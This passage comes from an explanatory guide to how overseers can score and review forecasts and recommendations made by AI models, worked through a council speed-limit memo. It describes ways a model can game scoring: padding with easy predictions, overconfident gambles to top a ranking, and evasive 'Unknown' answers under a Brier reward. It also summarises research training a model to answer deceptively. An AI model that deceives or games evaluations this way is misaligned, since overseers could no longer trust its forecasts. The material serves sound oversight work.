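Suppose the model gives the memo's forecast a probability of 80 per cent and the council extends the limit. If the 2027 count is below 180, the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the count is 180 or more, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The table compares these scores with those for other probabilities the model could have given.

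| Stated probability | Brier if right | Brier if wrong | Logarithmic if right | Logarithmic if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect the best score by stating the probability they believe. For the Brier score, the proof takes two lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but states p. Then:

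Expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can change only the first term, which falls to its minimum of zero when p equals q. If a model's actual estimate is 80 per cent, reporting that figure gives an expected score of 0.16, while exaggerating to 100 per cent raises it to 0.20.

Squaring the error is essential. If the score were just the distance between p and o, a model that assigned an event a probability of 80 per cent could get a better score by exaggerating, because its expected score would be 0.32 if it reported 80 per cent but only 0.20 if it reported 100 per cent, and lower scores are better.

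In practice, the Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but if a model gives an event zero probability and it happens, the logarithmic score is infinite, and so is any average that includes it. That may be appropriate if people will make important decisions based on the model's certainties. For a council's routine advice, the Brier score is easier to explain and less sensitive to one bad forecast.

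### Why one outcome says little

One failed forecast at 80 per cent is weak evidence about the model, and even 20 such forecasts are a small sample. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect 16 of the 20 to come true, but anything from 13 to 19 would be unremarkable. With 100 forecasts, the range is roughly 72 to 88. These figures assume the events are independent. Five forecasts about collisions in the same town could all fail because of one icy winter, so they provide less evidence than five unrelated forecasts.

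With enough forecasts, the overseer can find out why a score is good or bad. A standard calculation separates calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Group the forecasts by stated probability, then take:

- **Variance:** b(1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened.
- **Discrimination:** the average squared gap between b and the share that happened in each group.
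- **Calibration error:** the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share that happened in it.

The averages weight each group by its share of the forecasts. The mean Brier score equals the variance, minus the discrimination, plus the calibration error.

Three invented forecasters each predict the same 100 events, half of which happen. The second and third sort the events into the same two groups, one in which 80 per cent of the events happen and one in which 20 per cent do.

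| What the forecaster says | Variance | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless. The third knows as much as the second but is overconfident, which would be fairly easy to correct.

A score should also be compared with that of a baseline, a simple forecast anyone could have made. Suppose the town's records show that collisions fell by at least 16 per cent in 30 per cent of past two-year periods. A baseline forecast of 30 per cent would score 0.49 if the count falls below 180 and 0.09 if it doesn't. If the model can't beat baselines like this over many forecasts, the council could do just as well by using its own records.

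Li, Li and Cong (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* They asked six models for probabilities on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket whose outcomes were already known, without letting the models search for information. On the more recent half of the questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25, but most of the questions had the same answer, so always stating the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored 0.216. The smaller of two Qwen models scored 0.234, which is better than always answering 50 per cent but worse than always stating the overall share.

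The constant forecast had a slight advantage because Li and colleagues calculated it from the outcomes. The council could have used past records to get a baseline without that advantage.

### Forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports

Mandel and Barnes provide the best example of how to score forecasts made in prose. They studied reports on the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts wrote for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. Analysts and their managers had sorted 3,881 judgments into unconditional forecasts (60 per cent), conditional forecasts (15 per cent) and explanations of past or current events (25 per cent).

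In the internal versions of the reports, each unconditional forecast had a number attached unless its wording was too vague. For example, one forecast was that it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the division later judged the outcomes. They agreed on 90 per cent of the 50 forecasts that both examined.

About a fifth of the numbered forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the wording was imprecise. Mandel and Barnes excluded these and a few others from the main analysis. The remaining 1,514 forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.074. Always stating the overall frequency would have scored 0.240, the variance of the outcomes. Discrimination was 0.182 and calibration error was 0.016. About 94 per cent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent.

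The analysts were underconfident, especially on harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes tried moving the probabilities towards the extremes, for instance by changing 75 per cent to 90 per cent. This cut the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They chose the adjustment using the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones. They warn other organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the adjustment.

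The exclusions made the results look somewhat better, but not enough to change the conclusion. The Brier score rose to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes included the ambiguous outcomes with partial credit, and to 0.097 when they counted "could" and "might" as 50 per cent.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, suggests that the analysts did not just have easy topics, although nobody else forecast the same events for comparison. It translated words such as "likely" into numbers for 2,013 forecasts and again found good calibration and discrimination. The reports' key judgments, which were presumably not chosen for being easy, scored as well as the rest.

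An overseer copying this method would need to give numbers to conditional forecasts too. The analysts gave them only to unconditional ones, so the memo's forecast would have gone unscored. The overseer would also need to include the numbers in the finished reports. The analysts' reports left them out, so the scores measure how accurate the analysts were, but not whether readers understood how confident the analysts were.

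### Checking companies' promises against later filings

The Canadian analysts identified their own forecasts, but an AI pipeline has to find forecasts in someone else's text. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that this step can produce serious errors. The researchers examined the documents that 50 companies filed before first selling shares to the public. Three people read each filing and marked its forward-looking claims, including plans, expectations and commitments to continue existing practices. The researchers kept the 5,066 claims that at least two of them had marked.

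Ten language models then tried to find the same claims. Gemma 4 31B found 83 per cent of them, but only 16 per cent of the passages it extracted matched a human-marked claim. No model had a precision above 18 per cent, and the best F1 was 27.6 out of 100.

Some errors would make a later score unreliable even though the model had found roughly the right passage. One model merged a forecast of intense competition with a forecast about advertising budgets, although one could come true without the other. The same model reduced a claim with targets for profit margins and sales per square foot to a vague remark that sales might fluctuate, which left out the numbers needed to check the claim.

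The precision figures probably make the models look worse than they are. Kannan and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions allowed some statements that the human annotations left out, so not every unmatched claim is a mistake. Most of the models were also small or inexpensive. Still, an overseer should test the sorter and also test the extraction step on full answers.

Annotators followed up 1,000 of the claims in later company filings, with these results:

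| Outcome | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Delivered | 36.9% |
| Partially delivered | 29.6% |
| Not delivered | 3.1% |
| Reversed | 0.7% |
| Indeterminate | 29.7% |

The low failure rate does not show that companies nearly always keep their promises. The study's rules don't count missing evidence as failure. This is fair, but it lets a company avoid a bad verdict by not mentioning an abandoned plan. The companies also wrote nearly all the evidence themselves. Kannan and colleagues chose filings that contained letters from founders or chief executives, so the sample may include more lofty ambitions than usual. Because the claims had no probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

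Eight models also judged the outcomes, using up to eight retrieved passages for each claim. Their verdicts matched the human verdict on 18 to 44 per cent of the claims. Labelling every claim "delivered" would have matched it on 36.9 per cent, and three of the models did no better. Failures to find evidence or produce a valid answer counted as errors, so they account for some of the disagreements. For now, a person should confirm the outcome of any forecast that matters.

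### How models compare with expert forecasters

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

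The institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, many of which are about one-off events.

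The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this, and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but both points are fair.

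It also asks whether the systems are just copying market prices. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated that, after allowing for the number of comparisons, none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants had beaten the market price they were shown. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. There is no betting market on the council's collisions, so a system that relies on market prices would have nothing to copy.

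Metaculus runs a test that avoids the main objections. Its professional forecasters and the bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus uses other questions to select the ten best bots, then compares them as a team with a team of ten professionals. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and q is the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

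The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, which means they typically gave the actual outcome roughly 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually.

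The spring comparison found no significant difference between the teams, but that doesn't prove they are equal. It used 99 questions, and its margin of error ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Read loosely as percentages, this means the bots could plausibly have been anywhere from about 5 per cent worse to 2 per cent better.

Bots also compete against the public in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By September, an AI had reportedly won the Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

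The best AI systems are now about as accurate as expert forecasters on short-term questions with clear rules. But these are specialised bots that run several searches and combine many forecasts, and the council's memo did not come from one of them. In the spring tournament, the best bot that used just one model and Metaculus's standard prompt came 18th out of 173. The Claude models that Li and colleagues tested without search beat a constant forecast by only 11 to 15 per cent, although newer models may do better.

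No published study seems to have scored the forecasts that models volunteer in ordinary answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers only predictions that researchers can score and excludes "non-scorable narrative commentary". Answering a well-written forecasting question is a different task from deciding which forecasts belong in a memo and how confidently to word them. An overseer who wants to know how well a model does the second task will have to collect and score the forecasts it volunteers.

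### Leaked outcomes

Waiting for outcomes takes months or years, so researchers often test models on past events instead. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show how easily the answers leak into these tests. When they searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, the top results were about US politics, and at least one was misdated. January 6 became politically important only in 2021, so even a page with the correct date can hint at later events if the search engine ranks it using later knowledge.

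The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a tester in 2025 includes the question because its answer is known, the answer must be "no", since a "yes" could not be known until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10 per cent of the questions in one dataset were trivial for similar reasons.

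Some models seem to know about events after their official training cutoff, so Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as a safer limit. Li and colleagues counted questions as new if they were resolved on or after 30 June 2025, but their table lists later training cutoffs for three of the four Claude models, so those models could have seen some of the answers in training.

Asking a model to ignore what it knows isn't a reliable fix either. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, cites a study in which models pretending not to know about later events had very different Brier scores from models that didn't know. The simplest protection is for overseers to store forecasts before the outcome is known. Past events are useful for practising the procedure, but scores on them are weak evidence of how accurate a model will be.

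### Unclear outcomes and easy questions

Even careful question writers can't prevent every dispute. In spring 2026, Metaculus cancelled 30 of its 327 bot questions. An overseer should expect a higher rate for forecasts taken from prose, as in the Canadian study. Whoever decides the outcome should not see the model's probability, because it could influence the decision when the outcome is unclear. The overseer should report how many forecasts were void or ambiguous, and check whether the average score changes much when all the ambiguous ones are counted in the model's favor, and then when all are counted against it.

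Leaving out conditional forecasts whose conditions aren't met can also skew the results. Councils are presumably more likely to extend a limit when they expect it to work, so the scored forecasts would come mostly from favourable cases and might not show how accurate the model's other forecasts were. Forecasts that resolve decades later, or never, need a different kind of review.

The simplest way to get a misleadingly good score is to include easy questions. Suppose the memo's forecast fails and scores 0.64, but the memo also contains nine safe predictions, such as that the town will still have a police force in 2027. If the model gives each of these a 99 per cent chance and they all come true, they score 0.0001 each. The memo's average is then 0.064, better than the Canadian analysts' 0.074.

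Comparing the model's score with a baseline reveals the padding, because anyone could have scored 0.0001 on the safe predictions. The overseer should therefore report how much the model improved on the baseline, and separately show the forecasts that a recommendation depends on. Before seeing any outcomes, the overseer should also select the forecasts to score, taking either all of them or a random sample.

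A proper scoring rule can also fail to reward honest forecasts if only the top scorer wins. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model in 2023 that rates the next US presidential election a toss-up and has to answer many questions about politics in 2025. If it answers them all as if one candidate were certain to win, it has a 50 per cent chance of an outstanding score, while an honest forecaster will do reasonably well but probably not come first. An overseer choosing between models should therefore compare their scores over several unrelated topics and periods rather than pick whichever model came top once.

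## Judging forecasts before the outcome is known, or when it never will be

The police won't publish the 2027 collision count until early 2028, but the council has to decide about the speed limit in 2026. By the time anyone can score the memo's forecast, the council will have spent the money, and the model that wrote the memo will probably be out of use. Many forecasts in policy advice are about even later years. Developers have the same problem when they train models, and according to *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, waiting for events to resolve provides feedback too slowly. An overseer who needs evidence sooner can check whether the model's forecasts contradict each other, compare its forecasts with other forecasters' answers, or test the model on similar questions that resolve earlier.

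### If the council does not extend the limit

If the council votes against the extension, the memo's forecast of fewer than 180 collisions in 2027 is void. The police will still publish a count for 2027, but it can't show whether the forecast would have been right. A count of 170 would weaken the case for the extension, because the town would have got below 180 without it, but it wouldn't show what the extension would have done. If the count were 230, the extension might have prevented 60 of those collisions or none of them.

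If the overseer asks for two conditional forecasts, one for each way the council might vote, the difference between them may not equal the effect of the limit. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Governments are more likely to order people to wear masks when a pandemic is severe, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. Similarly, the council may be more likely to extend the limit after a bad winter on the roads.

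Karger and colleagues suggest asking forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and that everything else stays the same. For the memo, the question would be how many collisions the town would have in 2027 if the limit covered every residential street from tomorrow. This is a better question, but nobody will ever observe the town both with and without the extension, so no outcome can show how much the extension changed the number of collisions.

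### Looking for contradictions

Suppose the model gives an 80 per cent chance that an extension would bring collisions below 180 and, when asked separately, a 70 per cent chance that it would bring them below 200. Every count below 180 is also below 200, so the second probability can't be lower than the first.

One way to measure the contradiction is to imagine a trader who bets at the model's probabilities, using contracts that pay 1 if a forecast comes true. The trader sells a "below 180" contract for 0.80 and buys a "below 200" contract for 0.70, which leaves the trader with 0.10.

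| Count in 2027 | Trader collects | Trader pays out | Gain, including the 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 180 to 199 | 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 200 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

If the council extends the limit, the trader gains at least 0.10 per unit of stake, whatever the count. If it doesn't, both sides get their money back, but the two probabilities still contradict each other. The overseer can therefore find the contradiction in 2026 and ask the model to reconsider, even if the forecast never resolves. The check shows that at least one of the probabilities is wrong, but not which one.

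*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* automates ten checks of this kind. One checks that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent. Another, for conditional forecasts, checks that the chance that the council extends the limit, multiplied by the chance of a count below 180 if it does, equals the chance that both happen. If a model puts the first two chances at 50 and 80 per cent, it must put the third at 40 per cent.

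The researchers measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee in a market where the trader's own bets move prices, which makes the profits smaller than in the simple example above. A set of answers fails if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, roughly the profit from giving an event 50 per cent and its opposite 60 per cent. The memo's pair fails because it gives a profit of about 0.013. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the tests that paired an event with its opposite, and 18 to 27 per cent of the tests like the memo's.

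The researchers also compared eight language models, some with several prompts, to see whether fewer contradictions went with better Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. In the table below, a correlation of 1 would mean that contradictions tracked inaccuracy perfectly, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Compared with Brier scores | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
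|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Either of two events" check | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a college-level knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

By this measure, all ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than an ordinary exam did. A second, statistical measure of inconsistency predicted it better, with combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional check looks the most useful, but it was the best of ten on a small group of models, so its correlation would probably be lower with new models. These figures compare models with each other, and a model with a good average can still be wrong about the town's collisions.

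A forecaster can also be consistent and wrong. Suppose the model gives 95 per cent to a count below 180, 97 per cent to a count below 200, and 5 per cent to a count of 180 or more. These answers are consistent, but they are badly wrong if the count is 240. A model that answers 50 per cent to every question would pass at least three of the ten checks, even though its answers would contain no information about roads.

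This makes consistency a risky target for training. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove certain contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and their accuracy did not reliably improve. An overseer should treat a contradiction as a reason to send a forecast back, but should not trust a forecast just because no contradiction was found.

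### Predictable changes of mind

A reader can also find a problem in a model's reasoning before the outcome is known. If a model first puts the probability of an event at 70 per cent, and a reader can already tell that its final estimate will be higher, the first estimate should have been higher. Forecasters who respond properly to evidence sometimes raise their estimates and sometimes lower them, and the average change from any starting estimate is zero.

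*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this principle into a test. Another model estimates how confident the reasoning sounds at each step, and the score measures how well the starting estimate predicts the change. A positive score means the model's reasoning tends to move it further toward whatever it believed at the start. When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores.

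The test needs many questions, so it can reveal a pattern in a model's forecasts but not a fault in a single forecast. A model can also get a perfect score of zero by never revising its forecasts. He et al. suggest using the score in training but have not tried it.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The organiser splits forecasters with good records into two groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. More accurate predictions earn bigger prizes. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully has good reason to do the same and report an honest best estimate.

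For the memo, two groups could estimate the 2027 count with and without the extension. If a forecaster in one group says 175 and the other group's median is 185, the forecaster's squared error is 100 whatever happens in 2027, so the organiser can award the prizes the same week.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may all settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, but they would also win if they all said zero. Saying zero stops working if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the research, and expects careful researchers to reach the same answer.

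Private knowledge is a harder problem. A local engineer may know that the town's most dangerous junction will close in 2027, but using that knowledge could move their forecast away from the other group's median. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information, so that the other group probably knows the same facts.

An experiment tested these incentives on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as Covid cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win prizes only by lottery. The median scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The accuracy and matching groups did not differ significantly on this main measure, though the accuracy group did slightly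 better on a secondary one.

The result is encouraging, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, points out that the design was closer to "proxy scoring", in which forecasters try to match a trusted estimate. The superforecasters on the panel were competing on accuracy, so the experiment didn't test whether forecasters scored only against each other would converge on a low-effort answer.

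A second study came closer to the council's situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predicted US Covid deaths, both as things stood and under 13 possible sets of policies. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies by how many lives each would save in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can check those rankings directly, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under each set of policies.

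The forecasts without new policies could be checked against actual deaths. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the country had almost 317,000 deaths by the end of September. The teams agreed closely about policies but still made large errors about the pandemic itself.

### Peer prediction with language models

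Peer prediction is a broader family of methods that reward an answer for helping to predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it for evaluating and training language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely model B's answer is before and after reading model A's answer. Model A's score is:

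ln P(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer)

If reading A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20 to 40 per cent, A scores about 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 10 per cent, A scores about −0.69. A can score well without agreeing with B, because a good answer can also help the expert predict B's mistakes.

Qiu and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert model about one-sixtieth of its size, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on a much larger model's direct judgments of the answers worked less well. If this result holds more widely, a weak but trusted model could help supervise a stronger one.

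The method is not ready for the council's forecast. It was tested on questions that had known answers and came mainly from exams. Across topics within a subject, the correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In one test with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert model performed better in the same situation.

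### When the forecasters share a mistake

Models can also make the same error without any deception. Suppose three models were trained on the same optimistic news stories about 20 mph limits, and each gives a 90 per cent chance of a count below 180. Each also predicts that the others will give 90 per cent, so all three get perfect scores under reciprocal scoring. A fourth model that looked up the town's records and gave 40 per cent would get the lowest score.

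Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts from GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 resolved questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". Spiro concludes that they behave like a single noisy source, but the correlation probably exaggerates how alike they are. Two forecasters who say 50 per cent every time are wrong by the same amount in the same direction on every question, so their errors correlate perfectly even if they share no misconception. Spiro compares the figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, and human forecasts on the same 568 questions would be a fairer comparison.

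Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because models can choose different wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but it was often outvoted.

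More capable models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. Discarding low-confidence answers may not help much. In a small exploratory test of 46 questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from different companies were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

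An overseer should therefore choose a panel partly for its variety. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best combination of models on questions from a Metaculus tournament. Grok 4 ranked third on its own but was the hardest member of that combination to replace, because its forecasts correlated weakly with the others'. For the council, a road engineer and a simple forecast based on the town's past records might add more than a fourth chatbot.

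### Early indicators and similar questions

If the council extends the limit, the overseer can get some evidence before 2028. The model can also forecast average speeds on the new streets in March 2027 and collisions in the first half of that year. The overseer should record these forecasts at the same time as the main one, so that nobody can later pick the indicators that turned out well.

An indicator is useful only if it is related to the final outcome. To check whether the model's forecast depends on the indicator, the overseer can ask for the chance of a count below 180 if speeds fall by at least 2 mph, and the chance if they don't. If the answers are 82 and 78 per cent, the speed survey will be of little use in judging the main forecast.

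If the council rejects the extension, the overseer can ask the model the same question about other towns that have extended their limits and will soon publish figures. If the model gives an 80 per cent chance of a similar fall in each of 60 towns and only 30 see one, the memo's 80 per cent was probably too high as well. The comparison is imperfect because towns that choose to extend their limits may differ from those that don't.

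*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* applies a similar idea to training. The researchers turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions about events that had already happened, and rewarded a small model for correct answers and well-judged confidence. The consistency of its forecasts for dates up to 2028 then improved by 44 per cent on the trading-profit measure and 19 per cent on the statistical one, but nobody can yet tell whether those forecasts became more accurate.

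When the researchers rewarded the model using only a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" about 40 per cent of the time, with almost no confidence. Adding a separate reward for correct answers cut that share to about 4 per cent. An overseer who trains a model on a scoring rule should check that it still makes forecasts.

### Does short-range skill carry over?

Accuracy about near-term events may not show whom to trust about the distant future. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 experts and superforecasters about events in the near future and about risks to humanity up to 2100. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by then and their estimates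 of the long-term risks.

An overseer can't settle the disagreement over long-range estimates by siding with the most accurate short-range forecasters, because those forecasters disagree among themselves. Nobody can tell yet whether short-range skill helps with long-range questions, because nobody knows which long-range estimates are right.

The results on resolved questions are also a reason to be cautious about trusting a forecast because of the forecaster's reputation. Individual experts and superforecasters did no better than simple rules such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue". AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

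The tournament also asked people to predict each other's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters who were best at this put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, while the worst put it at 7 per cent. This is weak evidence for the lower figure. The best predictors may have understood their opponents' arguments better, but people with typical opinions can also do well just by assuming that others agree with them.

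Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested long-range accuracy more directly in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), using predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where expertise gave no advantage at short range. A model's short-range record may therefore help an overseer judge its long-range forecasts on the same topic, but the overseer should not assume that a model that forecasts elections well will also forecast road safety in 2040 well.

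### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on how long the outcome will take and how much harm a bad forecast could do. In the table, "low stakes" means that a wrong decision would do little harm or be easy to reverse. High-stakes forecasts need both the low-stakes and the high-stakes checks.

| Outcome known | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Within a year | Store the forecast and score it later | Check for contradictions, and postpone the decision if waiting is cheap |
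| In one to five years | Store the forecast and check for contradictions | Set early indicators, test the model on similar questions, and get forecasts from a varied panel |
| Later or never | Check for contradictions and mark the forecast as untested | Test the model on similar questions, use reciprocal scoring with a varied panel, and avoid decisions that depend on the exact probability |

The five-year boundary is a rough judgment. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for scoring forecasters against each other on long-range questions, but they concede that the gains in knowledge might be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

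The memo's forecast belongs in the middle row. A town-wide extension is expensive enough to justify the high-stakes checks. The other towns' figures should count for more than the panel's agreement because they are real outcomes. If every forecaster on the panel gives the extension a 90 per cent chance of success, but only half of their 90 per cent forecasts for similar towns came true, the council should plan for a chance much closer to 50 per cent.

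## Reviewing the reasoning behind value judgments

Even with a better forecast of what an extension is likely to achieve, the council would still have to judge whether the result would be worth the delay and the money. A judgment such as "The council should extend the limit" therefore calls for argument review, in which a reviewer examines the premises, inferences and omissions behind it without needing a known right answer.

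### Checking the memo's recommendation

The reviewer begins with the facts and hidden forecasts that the sorter found when splitting the recommendation, and looks for any the sorter missed. For example, the recommendation might depend on a forecast that other streets will respond as the trial streets did. That forecast could be wrong if the council chose the trial streets after an unusually bad year, because collisions there would probably have fallen anyway, and calmer streets have fewer collisions to prevent. The reviewer should write out the missing forecast and send it for the same checks as any other.

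Next, the reviewer tests the value premise that links these claims to the conclusion. "The council ought to adopt any measure that prevents injuries" would provide the link, but it would also justify a 10 mph limit, which the memo presumably isn't meant to justify. A more plausible premise would also require that no other use of the money would do more good. The memo doesn't compare other uses, so the reviewer has found a gap in the argument without taking a view on speed limits.

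Reviewers can also compare a recommendation with the model's advice in similar cases. Suppose the model advised the council last year against a pedestrian crossing that would have prevented as many injuries as the measure it now recommends, for the same delay and money. Unless the model can point to a relevant difference, at least one of the two recommendations is wrong, and the reviewer can identify the problem without knowing which.

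The last step is to look for omissions. The memo includes the delay to drivers but leaves out bus passengers, people on main roads that might take diverted traffic, and parents who might start letting a child walk to school. An omission matters if it could change the recommendation, so the reviewer can ask what the model would advise if, say, slower buses meant the town had to pay for an extra vehicle.

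### Two reviewers who accept the same facts

Suppose the model supplies the missing figures, and two reviewers, Ruth and Owen, accept all of them. The extension would prevent 12 injury collisions a year and add one minute to each of 15,000 car trips a day. That comes to about 91,000 hours of delay a year, or 7,600 hours for each collision prevented.

Ruth thinks the council should extend the limit. No driver loses more than a few minutes a day, and she wouldn't ask anyone to accept a broken leg so that other people could get home a minute earlier. Owen adds up the minutes. The total of 7,600 hours is about four years of full-time work, and he thinks that is too much time to give up to prevent one collision when most of the injuries are bruises.

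Ruth and Owen disagree about whether many tiny losses can outweigh a few serious ones, and better collision data won't settle that. Comparing similar cases may help a little. Ruth's reason, as stated, also supports a 10 mph limit, so she needs to explain why she would stop at 20. Owen needs to say whether he would raise the limit outside a school if the calculation gave the same result there. Either might qualify their principle or change their mind, but they might also both give consistent answers and still disagree.

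Their review is still useful. They agree that the figures are right, that the memo doesn't explain how it weighs minutes against injuries, and that it leaves out the bus passengers. They can also tell the council exactly where they disagree, so that the council, which residents elected to make such choices, can decide. A pipeline that accepted only "pass" or "fail" would hide the disagreement or make the result depend on which reviewer was on duty.

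### Rubrics for moral reasoning

Reviewing every recommendation like this takes a lot of time, so researchers have tried to turn expert judgment into checklists that a model can apply. One attempt, *MoReBench* (2025), contains 1,000 moral dilemmas in which an AI system either advises someone or acts alone. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each list.

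Every criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. The answer gets the weight of each desirable criterion it meets and each undesirable one it avoids, and a perfect answer scores 100. Here is a short invented rubric for the memo.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the memo earn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Considers people injured on the roads | +3 | Yes |
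| Considers the delay to drivers | +2 | Yes |
| Considers bus passengers and people on other roads | +2 | No |
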